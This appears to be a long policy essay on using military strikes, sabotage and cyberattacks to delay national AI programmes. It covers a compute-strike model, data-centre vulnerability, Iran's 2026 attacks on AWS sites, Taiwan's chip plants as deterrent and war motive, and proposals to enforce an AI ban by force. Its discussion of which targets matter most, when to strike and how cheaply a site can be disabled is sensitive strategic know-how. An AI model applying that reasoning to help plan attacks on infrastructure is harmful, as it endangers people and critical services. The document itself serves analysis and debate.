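An AI programme consists of chips, the data centres that house them, electricity, the plants that make new chips, staff, algorithms and trained models. An attacker gains little by destroying something the victim has copied, such as a trained model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Two trillion weights stored at one byte each take up two terabytes, so a developer could keep copies in a dozen cities.

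Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese laboratories, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. It attributes those laboratories' success to talent, loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation. If Anthropic is right, ideas cross borders much more easily than chips do, and chips are an attacker's most useful target.

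| Part of the programme | How the victim would recover |
|---|---|
| Trained models and code | Restore copies |
| Algorithms | Rely on records and what the staff remember |
| Staff | Hire and train replacements, or use AI to do more of the work |
| Chips | Buy new ones, if the plants still work |
| Data centres and power supply | Rebuild, with long waits for some parts |
| Chip plants | Rebuild over several years |

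Chips are useless without electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) identifies the time needed to get power to a site as the main constraint on new data centres. An attacker who cut the power could therefore leave thousands of intact chips idle, although the victim might move them to another site.

### A model of strikes on compute

In 2026, a researcher whom Oscar Delaney mentored built a model to estimate how long attacks on compute alone would delay the United States or China. The model sets a target for the "effective compute" needed to train a dangerous system, such as a superintelligence or an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half as much computation doubles the effective compute of every chip.

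The model then projects each country's compute, using a forecast of worldwide growth by the researcher Romeo Dean and Epoch AI's data on how much each country has and how it is spread across sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute. The model cuts this to 9% by the time of the attack because it assumes the United States will have partly blocked legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad. The rate at which compute improves algorithms comes from a separate model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The delay is how much later a country reaches the target after an attack than it would have without one.

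The smallest attacks hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's compute has little effect, because each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's did. The table shows why, using an invented country whose compute triples every year.

| What the attacker destroys | Compute just after the attack | One year later | Two years later |
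|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| 90% of installed chips | 10 | 210 | 810 |
| 90% of chip production | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Both | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Both, plus 90% of new chips as they arrive | 10 | 12 | 18 |

After losing 90% of its chips, this country would be about four months behind schedule a year later and only about a month behind after two years. It would also have lost the research it could have done in the meantime.

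In the model, the longest delay from attacking chip production is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centres. About a dozen plants at most make and package the most advanced chips, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years.

A medium attack hits both the victim's existing chips and its supply of new ones. It remains effective later in the race than an attack on only one of these, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones, but the peak delay is not much longer. A maximal attack destroys 90% of the victim's compute and then 90% of whatever the victim installs each month. This causes the longest delays but requires bombing a nuclear power every month.

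An attack would delay a rival's AI effort by roughly one to five years overall, but by no more than three years in any scenario where it comes in the last year before superintelligence. Even by a conservative count, the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some with several buildings that it would have to destroy separately.

As a rough check, another published estimate is that an AI company with a tenth of the compute for research would go through takeoff about six times more slowly, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. A takeoff that would otherwise last one year would then last about six, a delay of five years. This assumes the shortage continues throughout, but the victim would be trying hard to end it.

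### Pooling what survives

The victim could offset much of the damage by diverting compute from less important uses. In the model, the government gives 90% of surviving and future chips to the leading AI company, which uses them only for research.

Suppose the leading company has a fifth of the country's compute and uses 37% of it to serve customers, the share assumed in the model. That leaves 12.6% of national compute for its research. If an attack destroys 90% of the country's chips and the government pools the rest, the company has 9% of the original national total for research, a loss of less than a third. If the attack destroys less than about 86%, the company ends up with more research compute than it had before.

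In the model, pooling chips almost cancels the effect of a medium attack. A smaller attack on chip supply can even help the leading company if it alarms the government enough to pool chips. But pooling would take computing power away from hospitals, banks and other businesses, so a government might hesitate unless it already thought it was at war.

### Assumptions about software and money

The model's pessimistic results for strikes depend heavily on its assumption that AI will speed up its own development. Better algorithms let the attacked country do more with its remaining chips, and bombs can't reverse the progress it has already made. If self-improvement is weaker than the model assumes, a shortage of chips would hold the country back for longer.

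The model may also give compute too much weight. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and training across many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing beyond today's frontier. A strike would then achieve even less. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, a project that needed a gigawatt today would need only about 37 megawatts in three years.

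The model may overestimate how quickly victims would rebuild. It assumes the victim's government will pay whatever it costs to stay on the original schedule, but private investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to back another data centre after an attack. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending on compute by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's economic output. Few governments could replace private spending on that scale for long.

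Expanding compute also takes longer as the stock grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to the time needed to expand it. If compute grows more slowly, the victim would take longer to make up its losses, so an attack would delay it longer than in the model.

### Striking early on weak evidence

Attacks work best early, when fewer sites hold the rival's compute and most of the chips it will need do not yet exist. By the time AI systems are powerful enough to alarm a foreign government, the rival has already installed most of those chips. Destroying chip plants (most of the important ones are in Taiwan) then achieves little, and the attacker has to strike the data centres.

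But early attacks are the hardest to justify, as they were with nuclear programmes. A government would have to bomb chip plants because of a forecast that many of its own advisers might reject. Justifying an early attack is even harder with AI, because an attack on chip production would hurt almost every industry, including those in the attacker's own country.

The time gained may also be less useful than it seems. An attacker might want a few years to catch up or make AI safer, but the victim would probably spend them moving its work into hardened sites under military control. It would also have good reason to use AI against the country that had bombed it. In Patell and Guest's terms, the attack could eliminate the restraint that the rival might otherwise have shown.

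### Why China's position is worse

China would find it much harder than the United States to disable its rival's AI effort by force. It would have more sites to destroy, and its armed forces are less able to strike across an ocean. It also relies on American-designed chips, which it buys legally or smuggles in, so attacking the plants that make them would hurt its own programme too. The United States could then retaliate against China's smaller stock of compute.

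If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, as estimated, destroying 90% of American chips would still leave it with 1.6 times as much. China would have to destroy about 94% to draw level, without losing any compute of its own.

The United States would also have to attack dozens of targets in a nuclear-armed country, and a model of compute cannot predict how China would respond. Still, China's weaker position somewhat supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than its rival.

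### How easy is a data centre to disable?

The people who proposed MAIM think sabotage is relatively easy, because developers need large, exposed sites and an attacker can either corrupt a training run or bomb a data centre. The most detailed public evidence that individual sites are vulnerable comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security. They spent a year on the subject and interviewed more than 100 specialists. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers and intelligence officers.

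One of the soldiers estimated that an attack on a key part of the site would cost less than $20,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris therefore warn that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They removed the details of the method from the published version. They also say that cheap additions to the site would block the simplest forms of the attack.

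Repairs take this long partly because components are scarce. Some are on back order for several years, and Chinese factories make many of these components, including transformers and generators. Harris and Harris expect that China could slow deliveries during a race without announcing it. The strike model covers only compute, so it leaves out this Chinese advantage. China could delay repairs after an attack, or hold up new American sites without attacking.

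These estimates come from a walk through one building, and a firm that advises governments on AI security has an interest in finding problems. But Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the Harris brothers learned of an attempted attack on a component at a similar data centre, which would have closed it for months if it had worked. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about laboratory security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, agreed that Chinese attackers have the advantage over American AI companies, though he was talking about theft.

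Gladstone's findings are compatible with the strike model, because disabling one site is a much smaller task than stopping a country. At $30,000 each, attacks on 50 sites would cost a government only $1.5 million. Secrecy would be a bigger problem. If each of 50 teams had a 5% chance of being caught beforehand, the chance that none would be caught is about 8%. Attacking the sites one after another would need fewer people, but the rival would start guarding the remaining sites after the first attack.

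### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The 2026 Iran war has provided the first real evidence. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that the attack was deliberate.

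The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centers damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage, according to the company's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services went down in the region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

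AWS divides each region into "availability zones" of one or more data centres each, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In the UAE, the attack knocked out two of the three zones at once. In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and another in April, which made the whole region unavailable. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) describes a later cruise missile strike on the Bahrain site, which Iran claimed to have destroyed.

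On 15 September, six and a half months after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not restore access in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, and that it was still working on the other two (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Some who had not moved lost data permanently. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

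The long outage supports Gladstone's estimate that one successful attack can close a data centre for six months or more. Customers who moved their work elsewhere in time could carry on, which suggests that relocation can limit the harm. But repairing a site in a war zone is slower and less attractive than repairing one at home, so American companies might rebuild faster in Virginia or Texas.

We can learn less from the attack about stopping an AI programme. These data centres served ordinary customers, and no evidence has emerged that the damage slowed the development of a leading AI model. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so a few sites in the Gulf were probably a small part of its capacity. Iran also attacked during a war that was already under way, whereas a government starting one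 would have to expect a much stronger reaction.

### Sabotage without bombs

A state might avoid much of that reaction by using cyberattacks. A hacker who corrupted a training run could waste months of computing. Developers limit the loss by saving copies of the model during training. If they noticed the damage after a month, they could return to the last good copy, losing a month's training and the time spent finding the cause. Sabotage they never noticed would do more harm.

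The strike model paper predicts that cyberattacks will lose their effect with use. Each attack reveals a security flaw that defenders can fix, and after a few serious incidents companies would disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and screen their staff more carefully. Isolation would make attacks slower and more expensive to prepare, though it did not keep Stuxnet out of Natanz.

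A flaw in a widely used component could let an attacker disable many sites at once. Harris and Harris worry about the small chips that monitor temperature and power inside servers and keep working even when the servers are off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these chips. Harris and Harris recommend developing an American alternative, but think moving such supply chains to the United States or its allies would take years.

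Attackers could also work through local politics. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how a foreign state might encourage existing resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that supply them. This could delay construction without anyone breaking into anything, but the method would be slow, and many of the projects would face opposition anyway.

### Hardening, dispersal and secrecy

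Data centres are easiest to secure before they are built. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites might become "stranded assets" because their owners could not retrofit the necessary security. For new sites, Harris and Harris recommend having people who have carried out sabotage for governments look for weaknesses at the design stage. They accept that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks difficult enough that the victim can identify the attacker and threaten to retaliate.

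That threat would carry more weight if governments decided in advance how they would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an American strategy with a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning. Its suggested penalties for attacking AI infrastructure or stealing models include economic sanctions, which might at least discourage theft and minor sabotage. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a think tank, treats the uninterrupted supply of computing as a national security priority because government and military systems increasingly depend on it.

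The Iranian attacks have led the UAE to reconsider a major AI data-centre project, which it may disperse or put partly underground, according to The Times of Israel. Underground sites would withstand drones better, but they would still need power lines and a way to release heat at the surface, and an attacker could target both.

Dispersing compute forces an attacker to find and hit more sites. If a country divided its compute equally among 200 sites, an attacker would have to destroy 180 of them to remove 90%. Companies have instead concentrated their compute, because chips in one place communicate faster and because it is easier to secure power and permits for a few large sites. As training across distant sites improves, dispersal will become less of a disadvantage for them.

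Smaller sites would also be easier to hide, so a government that had bombed every data centre it knew about could not be sure it had found them all. It might have to keep watching and attacking for years.

Stronger defences would not necessarily make war less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that better surveillance and cybersecurity could make covert sabotage impractical. A state that still wanted to stop its rival would then have only missiles left, and using them would risk nuclear war.

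## Taiwan's chip industry as a deterrent and as a motive for war

In the model of strikes on compute, destroying chip plants delayed a rival for much longer than destroying data centres did. Most of the plants that matter are in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend. The two countries could fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, but the chips give them further reasons both to fight and to hold back, and analysts disagree about which are stronger.

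### Who makes the chips

A Bloomberg Economics report, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that in 2024 Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips (the kind that do calculations) and 31% of the capacity to make less advanced ones. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* puts Taiwan's share at 92% for chips of 10 nanometres and smaller. The two figures probably differ partly because of their dates and definitions, so the gap is not evidence that a third of the industry has left the island.

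Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, so AI developers depend on Taiwan more than most buyers of advanced chips do. They also need advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Nvidia alone holds about 60% of TSMC's capacity for the main packaging method, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026).

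TSMC is spending $265 billion on a complex in Arizona, where it plans ten chip plants and two packaging plants. Only the first plant was in production by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The company planned to start installing equipment in the second at the end of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. A plant usually needs a year or more after that to reach full output.

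Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can also make advanced chips, but switching to them is slow. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that companies that change suppliers must alter their software and have it certified again, and that chips are harder to stockpile than oil.

According to Hart, China's best chipmaker, SMIC, is one to two generations behind TSMC. American export controls have stopped TSMC from making its most advanced chips for China's largest technology companies. Those companies rely on SMIC, smuggling and the American-designed chips that Washington lets them buy.

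### The silicon shield

Craig Addison, a journalist who covered the electronics industry, argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that the world's need for Taiwanese electronics protects the island from China. He compared this need to the need for oil, which helped bring an American-led army to Kuwait's rescue in 1991. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase "silicon shield" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The phrase usually means that China would damage its own economy by attacking, that other countries would defend Taiwan to protect their supplies, or both.

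China has a lot to lose from a war over Taiwan. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021) cites an estimate that China's own plants made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. But Beijing's reasons for threatening Taiwan are political and much older than the island's chip industry. Chinese forces shelled Taiwanese-held islands in 1954 and 1958. A 2005 Chinese law allows force if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out, and Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would "never promise to renounce the use of force". Bloomberg's analysts think the most likely trigger for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently. A government that believed this might accept a deep recession to prevent it.

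The cost still matters, though, because China's political aims have been compatible with waiting. McKinney and Harris note that in 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that unification might take a hundred years. China's leaders also want economic growth and stability at home, which a war would endanger.

Export controls weaken this part of the deterrent. If Taiwan's plants stopped, American AI companies would lose most of their new chips, but a Chinese company that already bought its processors from SMIC would lose few or none. The controls do much less to reduce China's dependence on Taiwan for ordinary chips. In Bloomberg's war scenario, Chinese manufacturers would still be 30% short of chips, even after China stopped exporting its own. Washington faces a trade-off, because denying China chips also reduces what China would lose by attacking Taiwan.

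The evidence that other countries would defend Taiwan for its chips is also mixed. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and President Clinton sent two carrier groups to the area in 1996, when American industry depended on the island far less than it does now. The United States has other reasons to protect Taiwan, so it is hard to tell how much the chips add to its willingness to defend the island.

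Fighting for Taiwan would also do little to protect the supply of chips. Bloomberg's analysts expect that a war would probably damage the plants, cut off their power and keep engineers away from work. Dependence on Taiwan therefore gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker reason to join one that has already stopped production. Dependence might even make some countries less willing to help Taiwan. Cancian (2025) worries in *Lights Out?*, a study of a Chinese blockade, that other governments might press Taiwan to submit in the hope that a quick settlement would restart trade.

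### Slowing a rival by cutting off Taiwan

If American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan, China could slow American AI progress by destroying or isolating the plants. This reverses the silicon shield argument, because the more the United States needs the plants, the more China gains by stopping them.

Attacking Taiwan would gain China time but probably not the lead in AI. Suppose the United States has 16 units of AI compute and China has one, as current estimates suggest, and that losing Taiwan stops all new American supply. If SMIC added half a unit a year, China would need 30 years to catch up. If SMIC's output doubled every year from that level, China would need about five. In reality, the United States would still get some chips from Arizona and South Korea, and China would lose the American-designed chips it now imports. A Chinese government that simply wanted better AI than America's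 would therefore gain little from the attack, but one that feared an American superintelligence within a few years might think any delay worthwhile.

Attacks on chip supply work best early, and moving production out of Taiwan would give China another reason not to wait. Losing Taiwan would cut the American supply of new AI chips by 90% if Taiwan had been providing 90% of them, but by only half if its share had fallen to 50%.

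The best time for China to attack would therefore depend on its motive. If it wanted the island itself, it might prefer to wait, because its armed forces are getting stronger and the United States may care less about defending Taiwan once it has chip plants at home. It would have to hurry if the aim were to stop American AI, though there is no public sign that Chinese leaders think about Taiwan this way. It is hard to say whether the reasons to wait or to hurry are stronger.

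A blockade would be less drastic than bombing, and Beijing could lift it in return for concessions. Speaking at the event recorded in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that a blockade is an act of war but a "quarantine" is not. Because China regards Taiwan as its own territory, he said, it might present a quarantine as law enforcement, citing a breach of Chinese law on making or exporting chips.

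A naval blockade would disrupt Taiwan's chip supply mainly by cutting off fuel and chemicals, since finished chips are light and usually leave by air. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and wafers spend about three months in production, so a long power cut would ruin many partly finished wafers. War on the Rocks' *A Chinese Economic Blockade of Taiwan Would Fail or Launch a War* acknowledges that Beijing might see a blockade as a way to avoid the risks of all-out war, but argues that it would not avoid them.

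### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

People who fear that export controls could provoke China often compare them with the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and American oil shipments stopped. Historians disagree about whether he meant to stop them completely. Japan had bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States and had at most two years' worth in storage. Rather than withdraw from China, as Washington wanted, Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and they attacked Pearl Harbor partly to keep the American fleet from interfering.

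Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits the bargaining models well. Japan attacked a much stronger country because its leaders expected Japan to be even weaker if they waited. Tojo Hideki, the prime minister, warned in November 1941 that Japan would become a third-class nation within a few years if it did nothing. The case is also a warning against relying on the silicon shield, since Japan's leaders knew that the war would bring heavy losses and started it anyway.

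The comparison with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan fails in several ways, most of which make war seem less likely today. Chips last for years, whereas a navy burns its oil, so export controls slow China's AI development without halting it. China also makes some of its own chips and smuggles in others, while Japan produced very little oil. China's armed forces can fight without the newest AI chips, but Japan's fleet could not sail without fuel. The United States also has nuclear weapons now, which it did not have in 1941.

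Japan could also use the oil fields it captured in the Indies. Its engineers got much of the oil flowing again, though American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying it. TSMC's plants, by contrast, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, chemicals from Japan, and constant help from foreign suppliers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. China therefore has little reason to invade just to get the plants.

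But the AI case is also more worrying, because the United States needs Taiwan's plants and China might therefore benefit in an AI race from destroying them, even if it could never run them. Japan would have gained nothing by destroying the Dutch oilfields, because the United States had plenty of oil at home. The oil embargo is thus a poor guide to the danger, which does not come only from what China lacks.

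### Threatening to destroy the plants

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris made the best-known proposal for deliberately using the plants as a deterrent in their paper "Broken Nest". They think the United States can no longer rely on the threat of war to protect Taiwan, because the local military balance has shifted in China's favour. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore want to make Taiwan not worth conquering. The title comes from a Chinese proverb meaning that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

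McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They suggest making the destruction automatic, so that Beijing could not hope for Taiwan to change its mind at the last minute, and having the United States plan to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at SMIC's plant in Shanghai, and the United States could prepare sanctions on chip exports to China. McKinney and Harris cite the precedent of Sweden, which discouraged a German attack in the Second World War partly by threatening to wreck its own iron mines.

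They do not think any of these threats would be enough alone. They want the United States to combine them with a promise not to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would find it easier to wait. They concede that China could probably still conquer the island under this strategy.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that this was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without its foreign suppliers. In 2023, after the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the possibility of blowing up the plants, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also objects that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips, and recommends a chip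 embargo on China instead.

The threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants is also hard to believe. Once Taiwan had lost, carrying it out would ruin the island's economy without reversing the defeat. An automatic mechanism would make the threat believable, but a false alarm or a sabotaged trigger could destroy the plants in peacetime.

In 2021, McKinney and Harris proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded Taiwan. China could then still buy many of TSMC's best chips or products that contained them, and the threat deters a government that wants those chips or fears losing them. But if China's main aim in an AI race were to slow American AI, destroying the plants would serve that aim, so the threat might encourage an invasion.

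### War games over Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published the most detailed public war games on a conflict over Taiwan. They show what might happen to the island and its industry. They were not about AI, and each begins after China has decided to act, so they cannot show how likely that decision is.

Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, ran an invasion set in 2026 24 times. They used historical data and weapons performance to decide the results of battles, and varied the assumptions. The table gives the main scenarios. (The report counts the runs that favoured China as 19 in one place and 18 in another.)

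| Assumptions | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 3 | Two clear Chinese defeats and a stalemate leaning against China |
| More favourable to China | 18 or 19 | Three clear Chinese defeats, the rest mostly stalemates, no clear Chinese victory |
| More favourable to the United States | 2 | Two clear Chinese defeats |
| No outside help for Taiwan | 1 | Chinese forces in Taipei after 10 weeks |

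Most of the stalemates were going against China, but the defenders still suffered heavy losses. In the runs with the most likely assumptions, the United States lost an average of 270 aircraft and 17 ships, including two aircraft carriers in every run. Japan lost 112 aircraft and 26 ships, and China lost 155 aircraft and 138 ships. Of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost, Chinese missiles destroyed about 90% on the ground.

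The results depend heavily on whether one type of American missile can hit ships at sea, which is uncertain. The players also did not have to decide whether to escalate beyond each scenario's limits. Even when the defenders win quickly, Taiwan is left without electricity or basic services. This may be the most important finding for AI, because it means a failed invasion could stop the chip plants almost as surely as a successful one.

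CSIS followed this with 26 games about a blockade. In 21 of them, the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, from Chinese coastguards boarding ships to a wider war. In the other five, the players decided, and two of those games escalated to a general war in which American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan. All the games excluded nuclear weapons, and Cancian and his co-authors did not declare winners.

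In every scenario of the game, Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about 10 days. Without new supplies, its coal would last seven weeks and its oil 20 weeks. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, China sank 40% of the ships heading for the island. With American convoys, Taiwan usually got enough supplies, though often with heavy losses. In one run, its electricity production fell to 35% of normal but recovered within the game's 20 weeks. Taiwan and the United States each lost more than 100 merchant ships in that run.

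A blockade that stopped TSMC's plants for all 20 weeks without damaging them would eliminate almost 40% of a year's output, much less than destroying the plants would. Cancian concludes that a blockade would be neither cheap nor safe for China, because both sides would be under constant pressure to escalate. A Chinese leader who began one only to slow American AI would run most of the risks of a war over Taiwan for a modest delay.

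### The economic cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. According to the report in Insurance Journal, output would fall by 11% in China, 6.6% in the United States, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea. The 40% fall for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates a similar total of $10 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity.

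Estimates of the economic damage from a blockade differ more. Chatham House cites a Bloomberg forecast that a blockade would cut global output by 5%, while the Institute for Economics and Peace puts the loss at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8%. Both estimates depend on guesses about how many factories could keep running without Taiwanese chips.

The Bloomberg war estimate assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific region, that neither power attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. It also leaves out any exceptional effect on AI companies' share prices, which Bloomberg admits could make the loss bigger. Bloomberg thinks the global loss would exceed 15% if every industry that uses chips stopped.

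On these figures, China and the United States would each lose roughly $2 trillion of output in a year. A loss that large should deter a government fighting over trade or prestige, but it might not deter one that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence. Nobody has estimated how large a loss such a government would accept to prevent that.

### American and Taiwanese policy in 2026

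American officials have spent 2026 trying to bring chip production home. Earlier in the year, Taiwan promised more investment in the United States in return for lower tariffs. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that chip companies that did not manufacture in America would face tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a Taipei trade show that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability".

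The two governments disagree about how much chip production can move to the United States. On 1 July President Trump said that the United States would reach a 50% share of the chip market as TSMC expanded in Arizona. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied the next day that TSMC had 16 chip and packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that the United States could never build as many (TechNews, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*, 2026, in Chinese; Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Kung has an interest in saying so, because Taiwan's importance to its protectors depends partly on its chip plants.

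American promises to defend the island have become vaguer. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, did not mention Taiwan in a speech a year after he had talked of fighting and winning, according to Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean*. Asked about a proposed $14 billion arms sale to the island, he said the decision was the president's. In February, Bloomberg's analysts thought Beijing probably still regarded an all-out attack as too risky, but that the risk of one was rising.

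Taiwanese companies have mostly accepted that they must expand abroad. Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, told the trade show that firms now had to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". The expansion will take years. TSMC's third Arizona plant will not receive its first equipment until September 2027, the year in which Miles Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer.

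## Proposals to use force against AI projects, and the replies

An attack on Taiwan would damage a rival's AI projects only indirectly. Since 2023 several Western writers have argued for using force, or preparing to use it, against AI projects themselves. Some want an international ban on superintelligence, backed by force. Others want rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage. Jacob Stokes, an analyst in Washington, wants the United States to prepare for the possibility that China reaches AGI first.

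None of these writers can order an attack, but a foreign planner might take what they publish as a sign of American intentions, perhaps wrongly. In the 1940s, Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, but his view was not American policy.

### Enforcing a ban

In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to agree to end all large training runs, including military ones, and to track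 every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky's proposal extended to nuclear powers. He wrote that governments should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear war, and that the allied nuclear states should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes, not first use of nuclear weapons. He reasoned that a nuclear war would leave survivors but a hostile superintelligence would not. This argument depends on his near-certainty about what a superintelligence would do, because a government that thought the danger remote would see only the risk of nuclear war. Few officials took the argument seriously at the time. When a reporter raised his prediction at a White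 House briefing the day after the article appeared, people in the room laughed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a state defied the ban, they argue, other states should first explain that they feared for their own lives and ask it to stop. If it refused, the other states should destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strike, even if its owner threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

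In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft of such an agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed. Members would have to keep any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored site. They could respond to dangerous AI development with measures ranging from sanctions and cyber sabotage to destroying the hardware by force. The draft relies on the United States and China to lead the coalition, so the two states most able to break the ban would also be its main enforcers. If one cheated, the other would still have to decide whether to use force, as people fear could happen today, but it would have inspectors' reports to inform the decision. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

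Air strikes are also an odd way to enforce a ban with such low limits. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, which a state could hide in an office building. Bombing would be useful mainly against large sites, which are the easiest to inspect.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage distinguishes between using force to enforce rules that states have agreed on and using it without such rules. The distinction matters for the bargaining theory because a state that attacks to enforce a ban it also obeys is not trying to keep a lead, so its rival has less reason to fear what will follow. The rival also knows in advance what would provoke an attack.

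The distinction is clearest when the target has signed the agreement. Yudkowsky's 2023 article concerned a country that had not signed, and a treaty does not bind states outside it. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the authorisation of the Security Council, where five nuclear powers have a veto. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor.

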